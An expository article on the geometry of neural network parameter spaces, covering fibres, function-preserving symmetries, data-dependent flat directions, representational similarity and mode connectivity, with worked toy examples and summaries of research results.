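# The geometry of neural network parameter spaces and the behaviours they contain

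## What is a parameter space, and what does a point in it stand for?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which scale the signals passing from one unit of the network to the next. The rest are biases, which shift a unit's signal up or down. For a given architecture (how many layers there are and what connects to what), the parameter values determine the network's output for every input. A network with d parameters has a d-dimensional parameter space, and each point in that space stands for one complete set of parameter values. For large language models, d is in the billions.

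Researchers study the geometry of this space because vast numbers of points give networks that behave identically. Some of these points are far apart, while a short step in the wrong direction can ruin a working network. The way equivalent points are connected and the volume each kind of behaviour occupies bear on why trained networks perform well on new data and, more contentiously, on how likely training is to produce a network with harmful traits.

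### Loss, training and the parameter-function map

The loss is a number that is high when a network's outputs are far from the wanted ones. For n example pairs, each an input x with a wanted output y, Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, write it as

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, f_w(x)),

where w is the point in parameter space, f_w is the function the network computes there, and ℓ is the penalty on a single example. For numerical outputs the penalty is commonly the squared error. For outputs that are probabilities it is commonly the cross-entropy, which for a single right answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to it. Training usually means gradient descent: start at a random point, compute the direction in which the loss falls fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat.

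The training loss covers only the examples in the training set. To test whether a network has learned anything more general, researchers keep some examples out of training and measure the loss on those. A network generalises if it has a low loss on these held-out examples. A low training loss does not guarantee this, since a large network can fit its training examples and still be wrong on others.

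The loss depends on the weights only through the function they produce. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, therefore split it into two steps, one from parameter space to a space of functions and one from functions to a number. The first step has been known as the parameter-function map since *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The fibre of a function is the set of all parameter settings that the map sends to that function. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, prove as a lemma that every point in a fibre has the same training loss and the same held-out loss. Points in the same fibre give the same output for every input, so testing on inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart.

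### A network with two weights

A network with two weights, f(x) = abx, is enough to show most of this. It multiplies the input by b and the result by a. The parameter space is a plane, with a on one axis and b on the other. The function's graph is a straight line with slope ab, so the function depends only on that product. If the examples come from the line y = cx and the average square of the inputs is 1, the squared-error loss is (ab − c)², which is zero exactly on the fibre ab = c.

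If c is not 0, the fibre is a hyperbola with two separate branches. For c = 6, the points (2, 3) and (1, 6) lie on one branch and (−2, −3) on the other. Halving a and doubling b moves the network along its branch without changing its output. No continuous path within the fibre connects (2, 3) to (−2, −3), because a would have to pass through 0, where the slope is 0 rather than 6. Moving to the nearby hyperbola ab = 6.1 changes the slope and therefore the behaviour.

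If c = 0, either a or b must be zero, so the solutions are the two axes. They form a single connected set, but not a manifold. A manifold looks, close up, like flat space of some fixed dimension. Each branch of the hyperbola is a manifold because a short piece of it looks like a piece of a line. The axes don't look like a line at the origin, however far one zooms in, because four arms meet there instead of two.

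Trager and colleagues proved the general version for linear networks, which only multiply matrices. If the target matrix has the highest rank r that the architecture allows, its fibre has 2^k connected pieces, where k is the number of hidden layers of width exactly r. If the rank is lower, the fibre has one piece. The network abx has one hidden layer of width 1, so its fibre has two pieces for a nonzero slope and one for slope zero. With a third weight in the chain, the fibre for a nonzero slope has four pieces, as Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. Adding a skip connection, which carries the input past some of the layers, reduces the four pieces to three.

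The loss can also curve quite differently around different points on the same fibre. It is flat along the hyperbola, and this flat direction is the simplest case of degeneracy. Across the hyperbola, the loss curves upwards with curvature 2(a² + b²). For slope 1, the curvature is 4 at the point (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the two settings compute the same function.

When c is not 0, the gradient vanishes at the origin (0, 0) even though the slope there is wrong, so gradient descent started exactly at that point never moves. The origin is a saddle, meaning that the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The setting (1, 0) also computes the zero function, but its gradient is not zero, so training starts immediately. Trager and colleagues call points like the origin spurious critical points, because they come from the parametrisation and have no counterpart among the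 functions themselves. In deep linear networks, all spurious critical points are saddles, at least under the assumptions in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025). If each fibre is collapsed to a point, a network with m outputs has 2^m critical points, one of which is the global minimum. For abx there are two, the correct slope and the saddle.

### Function, behaviour and program

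Two networks can be "the same" in function, behaviour or program. A network's function is its complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Its behaviour is what it outputs on a stated set of inputs. Its program is the procedure it uses to compute outputs from inputs.

Agreement in behaviour is weaker than agreement in function, and how much weaker depends on the inputs and on how the output is described. If the only input to abx is x = 0, every setting of a and b outputs 0, so the empirical fibre (all settings that agree on the given data) is the whole plane. A single nonzero input shrinks it back to one hyperbola. If we record only whether the output is positive for positive x, the settings that give a positive output fill two quadrants of the plane instead of a curve.

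Larger networks show the same gap. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the million training strings equally well: checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and checking that the brackets nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. On strings such as ")(", which have matching numbers but do not nest, some models followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a small group seemed to use only the first bracket. In models with two or three layers, the random seed was one of the factors that determined which of the first two rules a model followed. The held-out strings came from the same source as the training strings, so a low loss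 on them did not show which function a network had learned.

Two parameter settings can compute the same function through different programs. In abx the settings (2, 3) and (3, 2) both output 6x, but one passes through the intermediate value 3x and the other through 2x. Whether that makes them different programs is partly a matter of convention. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case. It compares a network of four noisy units wired in loops with a chain that has no loops. At a delay of two updates, the outputs of both networks have the same probability distribution, so input-output trials at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The paper also examines ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention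 head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) carried the answer to a test task. In another, the smallest set found to carry it had five heads. The accuracies were 99% and 97%, so these two runs match in behaviour only roughly.

The program also affects what lies nearby in parameter space. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks with the same architecture that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. The other was trained from random weights to draw the same picture. Varying single weights of the bred network changed the skull in orderly ways, such as opening its mouth or making it wink, while varying those of the trained network produced meaningless distortions. This is a toy domain,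 and Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to display, though they published all of them. Still, the comparison shows that two points with the same behaviour can have very different neighbours.

### Three meanings of "neural manifold"

A "neural manifold" here means a continuous family of parameter settings, like one branch of the hyperbola. The network's behaviour can vary along such a family, and a fibre is the special case in which it stays constant. In *Walking the Weight Manifold*, Benjamin, Daruwalla and colleagues (2025) propose training a smooth surface of weight settings all at once, so that moving across it adapts the network to different tasks.

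Other authors mean the set of all functions that an architecture can express, also called the neuromanifold. For abx, this set is a line, with one point for each slope. In the slides *Neuromanifolds*, Kohn states that, for algebraic networks, the dimension of the neuromanifold plus that of a typical fibre equals the number of parameters. For example, a linear network with four inputs, two hidden units and three outputs has 14 weights, but its neuromanifold has only 10 dimensions, so a typical fibre has four. Marchetti and colleagues point out that neuromanifolds, despite the name, are often not smooth.

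A third usage concerns activations, the values inside a network while it processes an input. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that the activations for the days of the week lie around a loop in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The loop is in activation space rather than parameter space, because only the input varies and the weights stay fixed.

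### Volume, priors and noise

The hyperbola is a curve, so it has no area. Likewise, an exact fibre has zero volume if it has fewer dimensions than the parameter space. A useful measurement therefore has to include every setting whose function or loss is within some tolerance of the fibre's. It also needs a probability distribution over settings, because the parameter space is infinite in extent and has no uniform distribution. The volume of a region is then the probability that a random draw from the chosen distribution lands there.

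A common choice of distribution over the parameter space is the initialisation distribution, from which the starting weights for training are drawn at random. Each weight often follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero. The initialisation distribution serves as a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) recommends it for bounds on how well networks generalise. Each function f then has a probability P(f), which *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) describes as the chance of obtaining f by sampling the weights at random.

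We can work this out for abx. If a and b are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the slope falls within 0.01 of zero in about 3.6% of draws, within 0.01 of 1 in about 0.27%, and within 0.01 of 2 in about 0.07%. Slopes near zero are so much more likely because the band of near-solutions widens towards the point where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross. The local learning coefficient quantifies this effect in real networks. The figures depend on the prior, and slope 2 is impossible if both weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Gradient descent also doesn't choose weights by random draw, so how far these odds apply to trained networks is a separate question.

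Researchers often explore the parameter space around a network with a Gaussian perturbation, which adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. With σ = 0.1, the slope of abx typically shifts by 0.14 from the point (a, b) = (1, 1) and by 1.0 from (10, 0.1), so the same function is much more sensitive to noise at the second point. In d dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. For a network with a billion weights, noise with σ = 0.001 therefore moves the network a distance of about 32.

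The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)).

The KL divergence from p to q is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them can change its value. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 with natural logarithms, and 0.51 with p and q swapped. Applied to the output probabilities of two networks, it measures how much their behaviour differs. It can also compare two distributions over weights, such as the prior and a distribution concentrated on trained networks. Honavar and colleagues show that the divergence between distributions over weights splits exactly into a part due to different behaviours and a part due to different positions within fibres, and that only the first part affects the loss.

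With two weights, all the fibres can be drawn on a sheet of paper. With billions of weights they can't be drawn, and properties that were obvious for the hyperbola have to be proved or tested by experiment. Rescaling is one example of a symmetry, a change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) attributes a significant portion of the redundancy in real networks to such symmetries. What else leaves a network's behaviour unchanged? Do separate training runs end on the same connected piece, and how much volume surrounds each endpoint? What do most settings compute, and how many of those that fit the training data generalise? For large pretrained models, more practical questions are what a random step away from the model is likely to lead to, how safety varies across the surrounding weights, and whether the size of a region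 is related to the chance that training ends there.

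## Which changes to the parameters leave the behaviour unchanged?

Some changes to the weights leave a network's output the same for every input. These changes follow from the architecture, so mathematicians can list them without training the network. Other changes preserve the output on a particular dataset but may alter it on other inputs. In the small trained networks where researchers have counted both kinds, they found far more changes that preserve the output only on the dataset.

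### Symmetries that hold for every input

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of h units therefore has h! equivalent arrangements, about 4 × 10²¹⁵ for 128 units. These arrangements are separate copies, and permutation alone gives no continuous path between them.

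Rescaling does give a continuous path of equivalent settings. Each unit applies an activation function to its weighted sum. A common choice is ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's output. Varying c moves the parameters along a curve, like one branch of the hyperbola for the network abx. Each ReLU unit has its own scale, so a layer of h units has an h-dimensional family of equivalent settings. The S-shaped activation tanh doesn't allow rescaling, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its weights doesn't change the output. Each unit can be flipped independently, which gives 2^h equivalent settings for a layer of h units.

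When no activation function sits between two weight matrices, there is much more freedom. The product W₂W₁ equals (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) for every invertible h × h matrix g, which has h² free entries. The survey that Zhao wrote with Robin Walters and Rose Yu collects cases of all these kinds:

| Part of the network | Change that preserves the function | Size of the family |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of h units with the same activation | Reorder the units | h! copies |
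| Layer of h ReLU units | Scale incoming weights up and outgoing weights down | h dimensions |
| Layer of h tanh units | Flip signs | 2^h copies |
| Two linear layers with h units between them | Any invertible change of basis | h² dimensions |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a matrix by adding a product of two thin matrices of rank r | Any invertible change of basis between the two | r² dimensions |
| m units followed by batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values | Scale each unit's incoming weights | m dimensions |

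### Attention heads

Transformers have large linear symmetries because their attention heads multiply matrices directly. For each pair of positions in a text, a head takes the inner product of a "query" vector from one position and a "key" vector from the other. The resulting scores set how much each position's "value" vector contributes to the output. The matrices W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys, and the scores depend only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix U,

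(W_Q Uᵀ)(W_K U⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q Uᵀ(U⁻¹)ᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

If the keys have 64 dimensions, U has 64² = 4,096 free entries. The value and output matrices have the same kind of freedom, which adds another 4,096 free entries if the values also have 64 dimensions. Reordering the heads also leaves the behaviour unchanged, as it does for hidden units.

Many current language models have less freedom than this because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that the score depends on the distance between the two words. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, and U cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. The encoding splits the 64 dimensions into 32 planes and rotates each plane at its own rate. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show that the matrices that commute with all these rotations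 are those that rotate and scale within each plane, which takes two numbers per plane. The query-key freedom therefore falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64, while the value-output freedom stays the same. Tran and colleagues see this as an advantage because, with fewer duplicate settings, the same number of parameters can express more functions.

Grouped-query attention further reduces the freedom to change the parameters without changing the behaviour, because several query heads use one set of keys and values. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all heads in a group must then share the same rotation of the values. A layer with 32 query heads in eight groups has eight independent rotations instead of 32.

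Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters and no rotary encoding. Twelve layers of 12 heads, with 8,192 redundant dimensions per head, would give 1,179,648, or about 1% of the parameters. With rotary encoding, the same calculation gives 599,040. Wang and Wang also tested transformations on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The transformations they had identified as symmetries preserved the outputs to machine precision, and others produced large errors.

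### Are there other symmetries?

Mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that, under known conditions, permutations and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks. A similar result holds for attention, where changes of basis and reordering of heads are the only symmetries outside a negligible set of parameter settings.

ReLU networks are more complicated because their symmetries depend on the parameter setting. According to Zhao's survey, if the layers never get wider from input to output, or if they are all wider than the input, then a set of settings with positive volume has only the permutation and rescaling symmetries. Other settings have additional, "hidden" symmetries. In experiments that the survey describes, the chance that a network has no hidden symmetry rises with width and falls with depth.

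Liam Carroll's sequence of posts *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* shows that ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 and ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) are the same function, although no permutation or rescaling turns one expression into the other. It also gives an example with a spare unit, where ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) equals ReLU(x) whenever w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and add up to 1. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of exactly matching special settings like these. Carroll argues that the settings still matter because all weights close to one of them compute almost the same function.

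### Freedom that depends on the data

More parameter changes leave the behaviour unchanged if the inputs are restricted, as Carroll also points out. Suppose that all inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that a network contains the term q·ReLU(x − 2). The term is zero on all these inputs, so q can take any value without affecting the output. At x = 3 the term equals q, so two networks that differ only in q can give arbitrarily different outputs there, even though they agree on every input between −1 and 1.

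Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, look for this kind of freedom in trained networks. They define a flat ocean around a network θ₀ as a convex set O of parameter settings that satisfies

‖F_X(θ) − F_X(θ₀)‖_X ≤ ε for every θ in O.

F_X(θ) lists the outputs on all examples in the dataset X, and the norm is the root-mean-square size of the change per example. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. The set must also extend both ways from the network θ₀ in every direction in which it extends at all. The ocean is exact if ε = 0, and most of the tests use ε = 0.001.

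An exact ocean must be convex, which makes it a stricter idea than the empirical fibre. In the model abx, the parameters that give a fixed nonzero slope form a hyperbola, which contains no straight segment and therefore no exact ocean. For slope zero, each of the two axes is an exact ocean, but their union is not, because the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (½, ½), where the slope is ¼.

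To find oceans, Lanzillotta and Hofmann split the network's response to a change w in the parameters into three terms that add up exactly:

ΔF_X(w) = J_X w + P(w) + A(w).

J_X w is the first-order response, and P(w) collects the interactions between changes in different layers. Together they describe a "frozen" network, which replaces each unit's activation function with its tangent line at θ₀, separately for each example. In a frozen ReLU network, each unit stays on or off for each example as it was at θ₀. The frozen network's output is a polynomial in the parameter changes, of degree at most one more than the number of hidden layers. A(w) is the remainder, which for ReLU comes from units that switch on or off.

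All three terms appear in a network with one hidden unit, q·ReLU(wx). Suppose q = w = 1 and the input is x = 1, and we add s to q and t to w. The frozen output is (1 + s)(1 + t) = 1 + s + t + st, so the first-order response is s + t and the interaction is st. While t > −1, the unit stays on and the remainder is zero. At t = −2 the unit is off and the true output is 0, but the frozen output is −(1 + s), so the remainder is 1 + s.

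This split makes the search manageable because a polynomial that is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the origin in a linear space is zero on the whole space. Lanzillotta and Hofmann can therefore use linear algebra to find spaces where the frozen response vanishes, and then measure separately how far the real network's parameters can move before the remainder becomes noticeable.

### Where the free directions come from

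If we change a single layer by adding a matrix A to its weights, the frozen output on example i changes by D_i A h_i, where h_i is the vector entering the layer and D_i maps the resulting change in the layer's output to the change in the frozen output. This product can be zero on every example in three ways.

The matrix A may act only on input features that never occur in the data, for example by changing a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every image. Such changes are harmless at any size. Alternatively, A may change the layer's output only in directions that the later layers cancel. The remaining harmless changes connect an input feature that appears in some examples to a route to the output that is active only in others. In ReLU networks, this mostly happens because units are inactive on the relevant examples. A unit's incoming weights matter only when the unit is on, so if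 it is on for a few images, only those images constrain the weights.

The main experiments use MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with each image compressed to 256 numbers. The standard network has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and trains on squared error. Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured its free directions on a fixed set of 10,000 training images. With ten outputs per image, this gives 100,000 equations for a layer with 16,512 parameters, so any remaining freedom isn't due to a shortage of data.

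In one run, after 500 passes through the training data, the third hidden layer had 14,696 free directions, 89% of its parameters. The count was

128 × 42 + 87 × 78 + 2,534 = 14,696,

where the three terms are unused input features, cancelled outputs and missing pairings. The 42 and the 78 have a simple origin. They are the numbers of units in the second and third hidden layers that were inactive on all 10,000 images. Nearly all the missing pairings, at least at the earlier stages where the paper breaks them down, came from units that were active on only some images. So most of the freedom in these networks comes from units that are off.

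The share of free parameters grows during training. When the error on the training images first fell to 0.1%, an average of 21.5% of the second hidden layer's parameters and 47.5% of the third's were free. By the end, the shares were 62.7% and 90.9%. The earlier free directions largely remained free, with over 99% overlap between the earlier and final spaces. Why training does this is an open question. Networks with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that never switches off completely, kept their earlier free directions less well.

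The free share also depends on the network's size. In the second hidden layer, it rose from 6.7% with 32 units per layer to 87.9% with 256. At a width of 128, adding hidden layers reduced that layer's free share from 79.9% with two to zero with five, though the last layer of the deepest network was still 96.9% free.

Directions that leave the behaviour unchanged in one layer can change it when combined across layers, because a change in an early layer alters what the later layers receive. In three networks with 64 units per layer, however, all the single-layer directions could be combined without changing the behaviour. They added up to 4,088 dimensions on average, about 16% of the number of parameters. The rescaling symmetry accounts for only 192 dimensions in the same networks, under 1%.

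### How far the free directions extend

In one network of width 64, the median distance the parameters could move along free directions before the outputs changed by more than 0.001 was about 300 times the distance for generic directions. For every ReLU network of this type that they tested, Lanzillotta and Hofmann also show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of free directions were safe at all tested distances up to 0.316, which is more than 100 times the distance for generic directions. This statistical guarantee doesn't cover the worst direction, which a random sample in thousands of dimensions could easily miss. The volume of such lopsided regions is also hard to estimate.

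The safe distance usually extends well beyond the point where the first unit switches on or off, because many early switches change the output too little to register. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann added a training penalty that kept units away from their switching points, the first switch came later, but in five of six runs the outputs started to change at the same tested distance as before.

GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use, has no perfectly flat part. The GELU networks tested showed no clear exact free directions, but they had a similarly large set of approximate ones. In the third hidden layer, moving up to distance 1 along any of the 256 directions sampled per run changed the output by less than 0.001. By distance 10, the change exceeded 0.001 in every sampled direction.

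There is less evidence for larger networks. The method found 6,190 exact directions among the roughly 4.8 million parameters in the final layers of a vision transformer. In one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, it found 10,171 among 2.4 million parameters, all from five rarely active channels. These are lower bounds because a full count would have taken too much computation, and it is still unclear whether large models have shares as high as those found on MNIST.

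### The same loss with different outputs

If the outputs on the training data don't change, neither does the loss. But the outputs can change while the loss stays the same, because the loss reduces all the outputs to one number. For example, if the target is (1, 0), the outputs (0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1) both have a squared error of 0.01.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann copied a partly trained network, trained both copies further with the data in different orders, and then moved in a straight line through parameter space from one to the other. The loss stayed low along most of these lines, which is the usual test for whether trained networks are connected. On held-out images, the loss and the error rate also stayed steady, but the outputs visibly varied.

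Exact flatness of the loss is a better guide to unchanged behaviour than approximate flatness. In the three networks of width 64, almost all directions in which the loss had numerically zero curvature lay inside the oceans, where the loss was flat because the outputs were constant. With a looser threshold for flatness, the overlap between the flat directions and the oceans shrank.

### Inputs outside the dataset

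Each new input adds equations that a free direction must satisfy, so for a fixed network, more data can remove free directions but never add them. How many it removes depends on why they were free.

In the fully trained MNIST networks, adding 10,000 new digit images left between 93.8% and 99.0% of the free dimensions in the second and third hidden layers. Earlier in training, when the error had just reached 0.1%, the second hidden layer lost 16–32% of its free dimensions. Random noise and photographs of house numbers removed no more dimensions than the new digits did. With noise, 99.9% remained in the second hidden layer and 98.9% in the third, and with house numbers, between 96.7% and 99.4% remained. The input layer, however, lost its free dimensions on a larger set of images.

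These percentages count dimensions and don't measure how much behaviour stays the same. If 2% of the dimensions are lost, a random step within the original space typically has a component along the lost dimensions that is about 14% as long as the step itself (the square root of 0.02). That component can change the outputs on the new inputs.

A thousand images with ten outputs each give 10,000 equations, so a layer with 16,512 parameters must have at least 6,512 free directions, whatever the network has learned. In a network trained on 1,000 images, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found exactly 6,512 in each of the second and third hidden layers. Changing both layers freely at once failed their test, and the compatible combinations they found had 6,719 or 7,999 dimensions in total, depending on which layer they started with. When they moved along free directions built from 1,000 images, the outputs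 on other images changed immediately, while the outputs on those 1,000 stayed the same at first.

Parameter changes that have no effect because they involve only inactive units thus remain harmless on new inputs, as long as those inputs leave the units off. Changes that have no effect only because the dataset gives too few equations may still affect the outputs on other inputs. Large models have many changes of this second kind. A layer of the vision transformer has 2,362,368 parameters, and 10,000 images with 45 outputs each give only 450,000 equations. At least 1.9 million directions therefore have no first-order effect on those images, but counting alone gives no reason to expect the same on others.

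Training on more data has a separate effect, because it produces a different network. Networks trained on all 60,000 images had more free directions than networks trained on only 1,000 of them, when both were measured on those same 1,000 images.

### What symmetries do to internal representations

Researchers often compare networks with each other, or with brains, by their internal activity. A common method is to compute the inner product of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs and collect the results in a similarity matrix. Symmetries of the parameters can change this matrix without changing the function the network computes.

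Suppose one ReLU unit outputs 1 on inputs A and B, and another outputs 1 on B and C. The similarity is 1 both between A and B and between B and C. If we multiply the first unit's output by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function, but the similarity between A and B rises to 100 while the similarity between B and C stays at 1.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of symmetries in networks with one hidden layer can change the representation only by adding, duplicating and scaling features, or by undoing these operations. An added feature can be a unit with outgoing weights of zero, which affects the similarity matrix but not the output. The matrix splits into an essential part, from features the function needs, and an auxiliary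 part, from the other features.

Theiss and colleagues use the example of XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two bits is 1. Gradient descent found six different solutions with two ReLU units each. These fell into two families that both solve the task but compute different functions, and their similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers then added a feature from one family to a network from the other without changing its output. By duplicating and scaling this feature, they brought the network's similarity matrix close to that of the family the feature came from. Two networks can therefore compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated representations, or different functions with very similar ones.

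Extra width makes this worse in ReLU networks, because the range of possible correlations with any fixed reference matrix grows with the number of units until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If the test inputs are few enough compared with their dimension, those limits are generally −1 and 1. With ten such inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to get arbitrarily close to either limit.

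A rule for choosing among equivalent settings can remove the ambiguity. Theiss and colleagues consider the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Under certain conditions, which all six XOR solutions meet, every such minimum has the same similarity matrix at any width. At these minima, the auxiliary features disappear, and each remaining feature affects the matrix in proportion to its contribution to the function. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, pushes networks towards such a minimum, but the theorem applies only to networks that reach one exactly.

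## Are separately trained networks joined by low-loss paths, and does behaviour hold along them?

The symmetries and free directions around a single network don't show whether two training runs with different random starts end in the same connected region of low-loss settings. Before 2018, researchers usually pictured separate valleys, because the loss is high on the straight line between two such networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured test error along this line on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Halfway between two separately trained VGG-16 image classifiers, the error reached 90%, no better than random guessing. For two newer designs, ResNet-158 and Wide ResNet-28-10, the worst errors on the line were 80% and 66%.

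The loss barrier between two networks θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of { L(λθ₁ + (1−λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1−λ)L(θ₂)] }.

Two networks are mode connected if some path between them keeps the loss about as low as at the ends, and linearly mode connected if the straight line does. For the network abx with target slope 6, the straight line from (2, 3) to (−2, −3) passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 36, so the barrier is 36. The points (2, 3) and (1, 6) lie on the same branch of the hyperbola of solutions. The straight line between them stays close to the solutions and has a barrier of about 0.56, while the curved path along the branch has no barrier.

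### Curved paths

To find a curved path, Garipov and colleagues kept the two trained networks w₁ and w₂ fixed and placed one movable point θ between them. The path was either two straight segments meeting at θ or the smooth curve

φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂.

They then trained θ by repeatedly picking a random t between 0 and 1, computing the loss of the network at φ(t), and moving θ slightly in the direction that lowers it. One bend was enough to keep training loss and test error nearly constant along the finished paths in a range of architectures. The paths aren't unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 units apart, produced bends 29.6 units apart.

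Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same result with a method from molecular physics. The method places a chain of networks along the straight line between two trained networks, then moves each one downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain so that they don't slide towards the ends. Where the loss still rises between neighbours, it inserts more networks. The training loss along the resulting paths was essentially the same as at the ends, while the test error rate rose slightly. Extrapolating from ten networks per architecture, Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all parameter settings below some low loss threshold form one connected region. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found low-loss regions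 of several dimensions that connect many trained networks at once.

The behaviour changes along these paths even though the loss doesn't. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint (t = 0) with those of a network further along the curve, which ends at t = 1. From t = 0.4 onwards, the pair had as low a test error as the average of the two endpoints, which requires the two networks to make different mistakes. Symmetries such as rescaling therefore can't fully explain the paths, because they would leave every prediction the same.

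### Straight paths after shared training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two networks must share before a low-error straight path connects them. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order and different random image alterations. They measured the error along the straight line between the two trained networks and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

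When the two copies started from identical weights but shared no training (k = 0), only a small network for handwritten digits had no barrier. For the larger classifiers, error on the path between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough to remove the barrier for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% was enough for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. To check whether later splits helped only because the copies had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on the CIFAR-10 networks with a full-length run after each split, and found the same barriers.

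The result helped explain when pruning works. The sparse subnetworks that Frankle and colleagues extracted reached full accuracy only when training them with different data orders produced linearly connected solutions. A small part of a network that can train on its own to the accuracy of the whole is called a "winning ticket". According to *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of methods for combining trained networks, linearly connected solutions from the same starting point also share a winning ticket.

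### Reordering the units first

Networks with different random starts may learn similar features but store them in different orders. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated features. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. If this network is averaged with a copy whose two hidden units are swapped, the incoming weights become zero, so the result outputs 0 for every x. Undoing the swap before averaging removes the loss barrier between the two networks.

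In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this accounts for all the barriers between sufficiently wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give the informal version: most SGD solutions belong to a set in which, after suitable reordering of the units, no barrier separates any two members. They tested it with three ways of finding the reordering. The most intuitive one has four steps:

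1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations of every hidden unit.
2. In each layer, find the one-to-one pairing of units whose activations agree best. Fast exact algorithms exist for this.
3. Reorder the units of the second network to match, which leaves its function unchanged.
4. Measure the loss on the straight line between the first network and the reordered one.

A second method pairs units by their weights and needs no data. Finding the best pairing for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so the method improves the pairing one layer at a time until nothing changes, usually within seconds or minutes. The third method searches for the pairing that gives the lowest loss halfway between the networks. It works best but takes far more computation.

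All three methods removed the barrier for networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, networks of standard width kept a barrier, but it shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero for large ResNets. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspect it would be smaller for wider networks there too. They also constructed a pair of low-loss networks that no permutation can connect linearly. SGD didn't produce that pair, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that the architecture alone can't guarantee linear connectivity. A failed search for a suitable permutation can't refute the conjecture for a realistic network either, because ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ permutations, too many to try them all.

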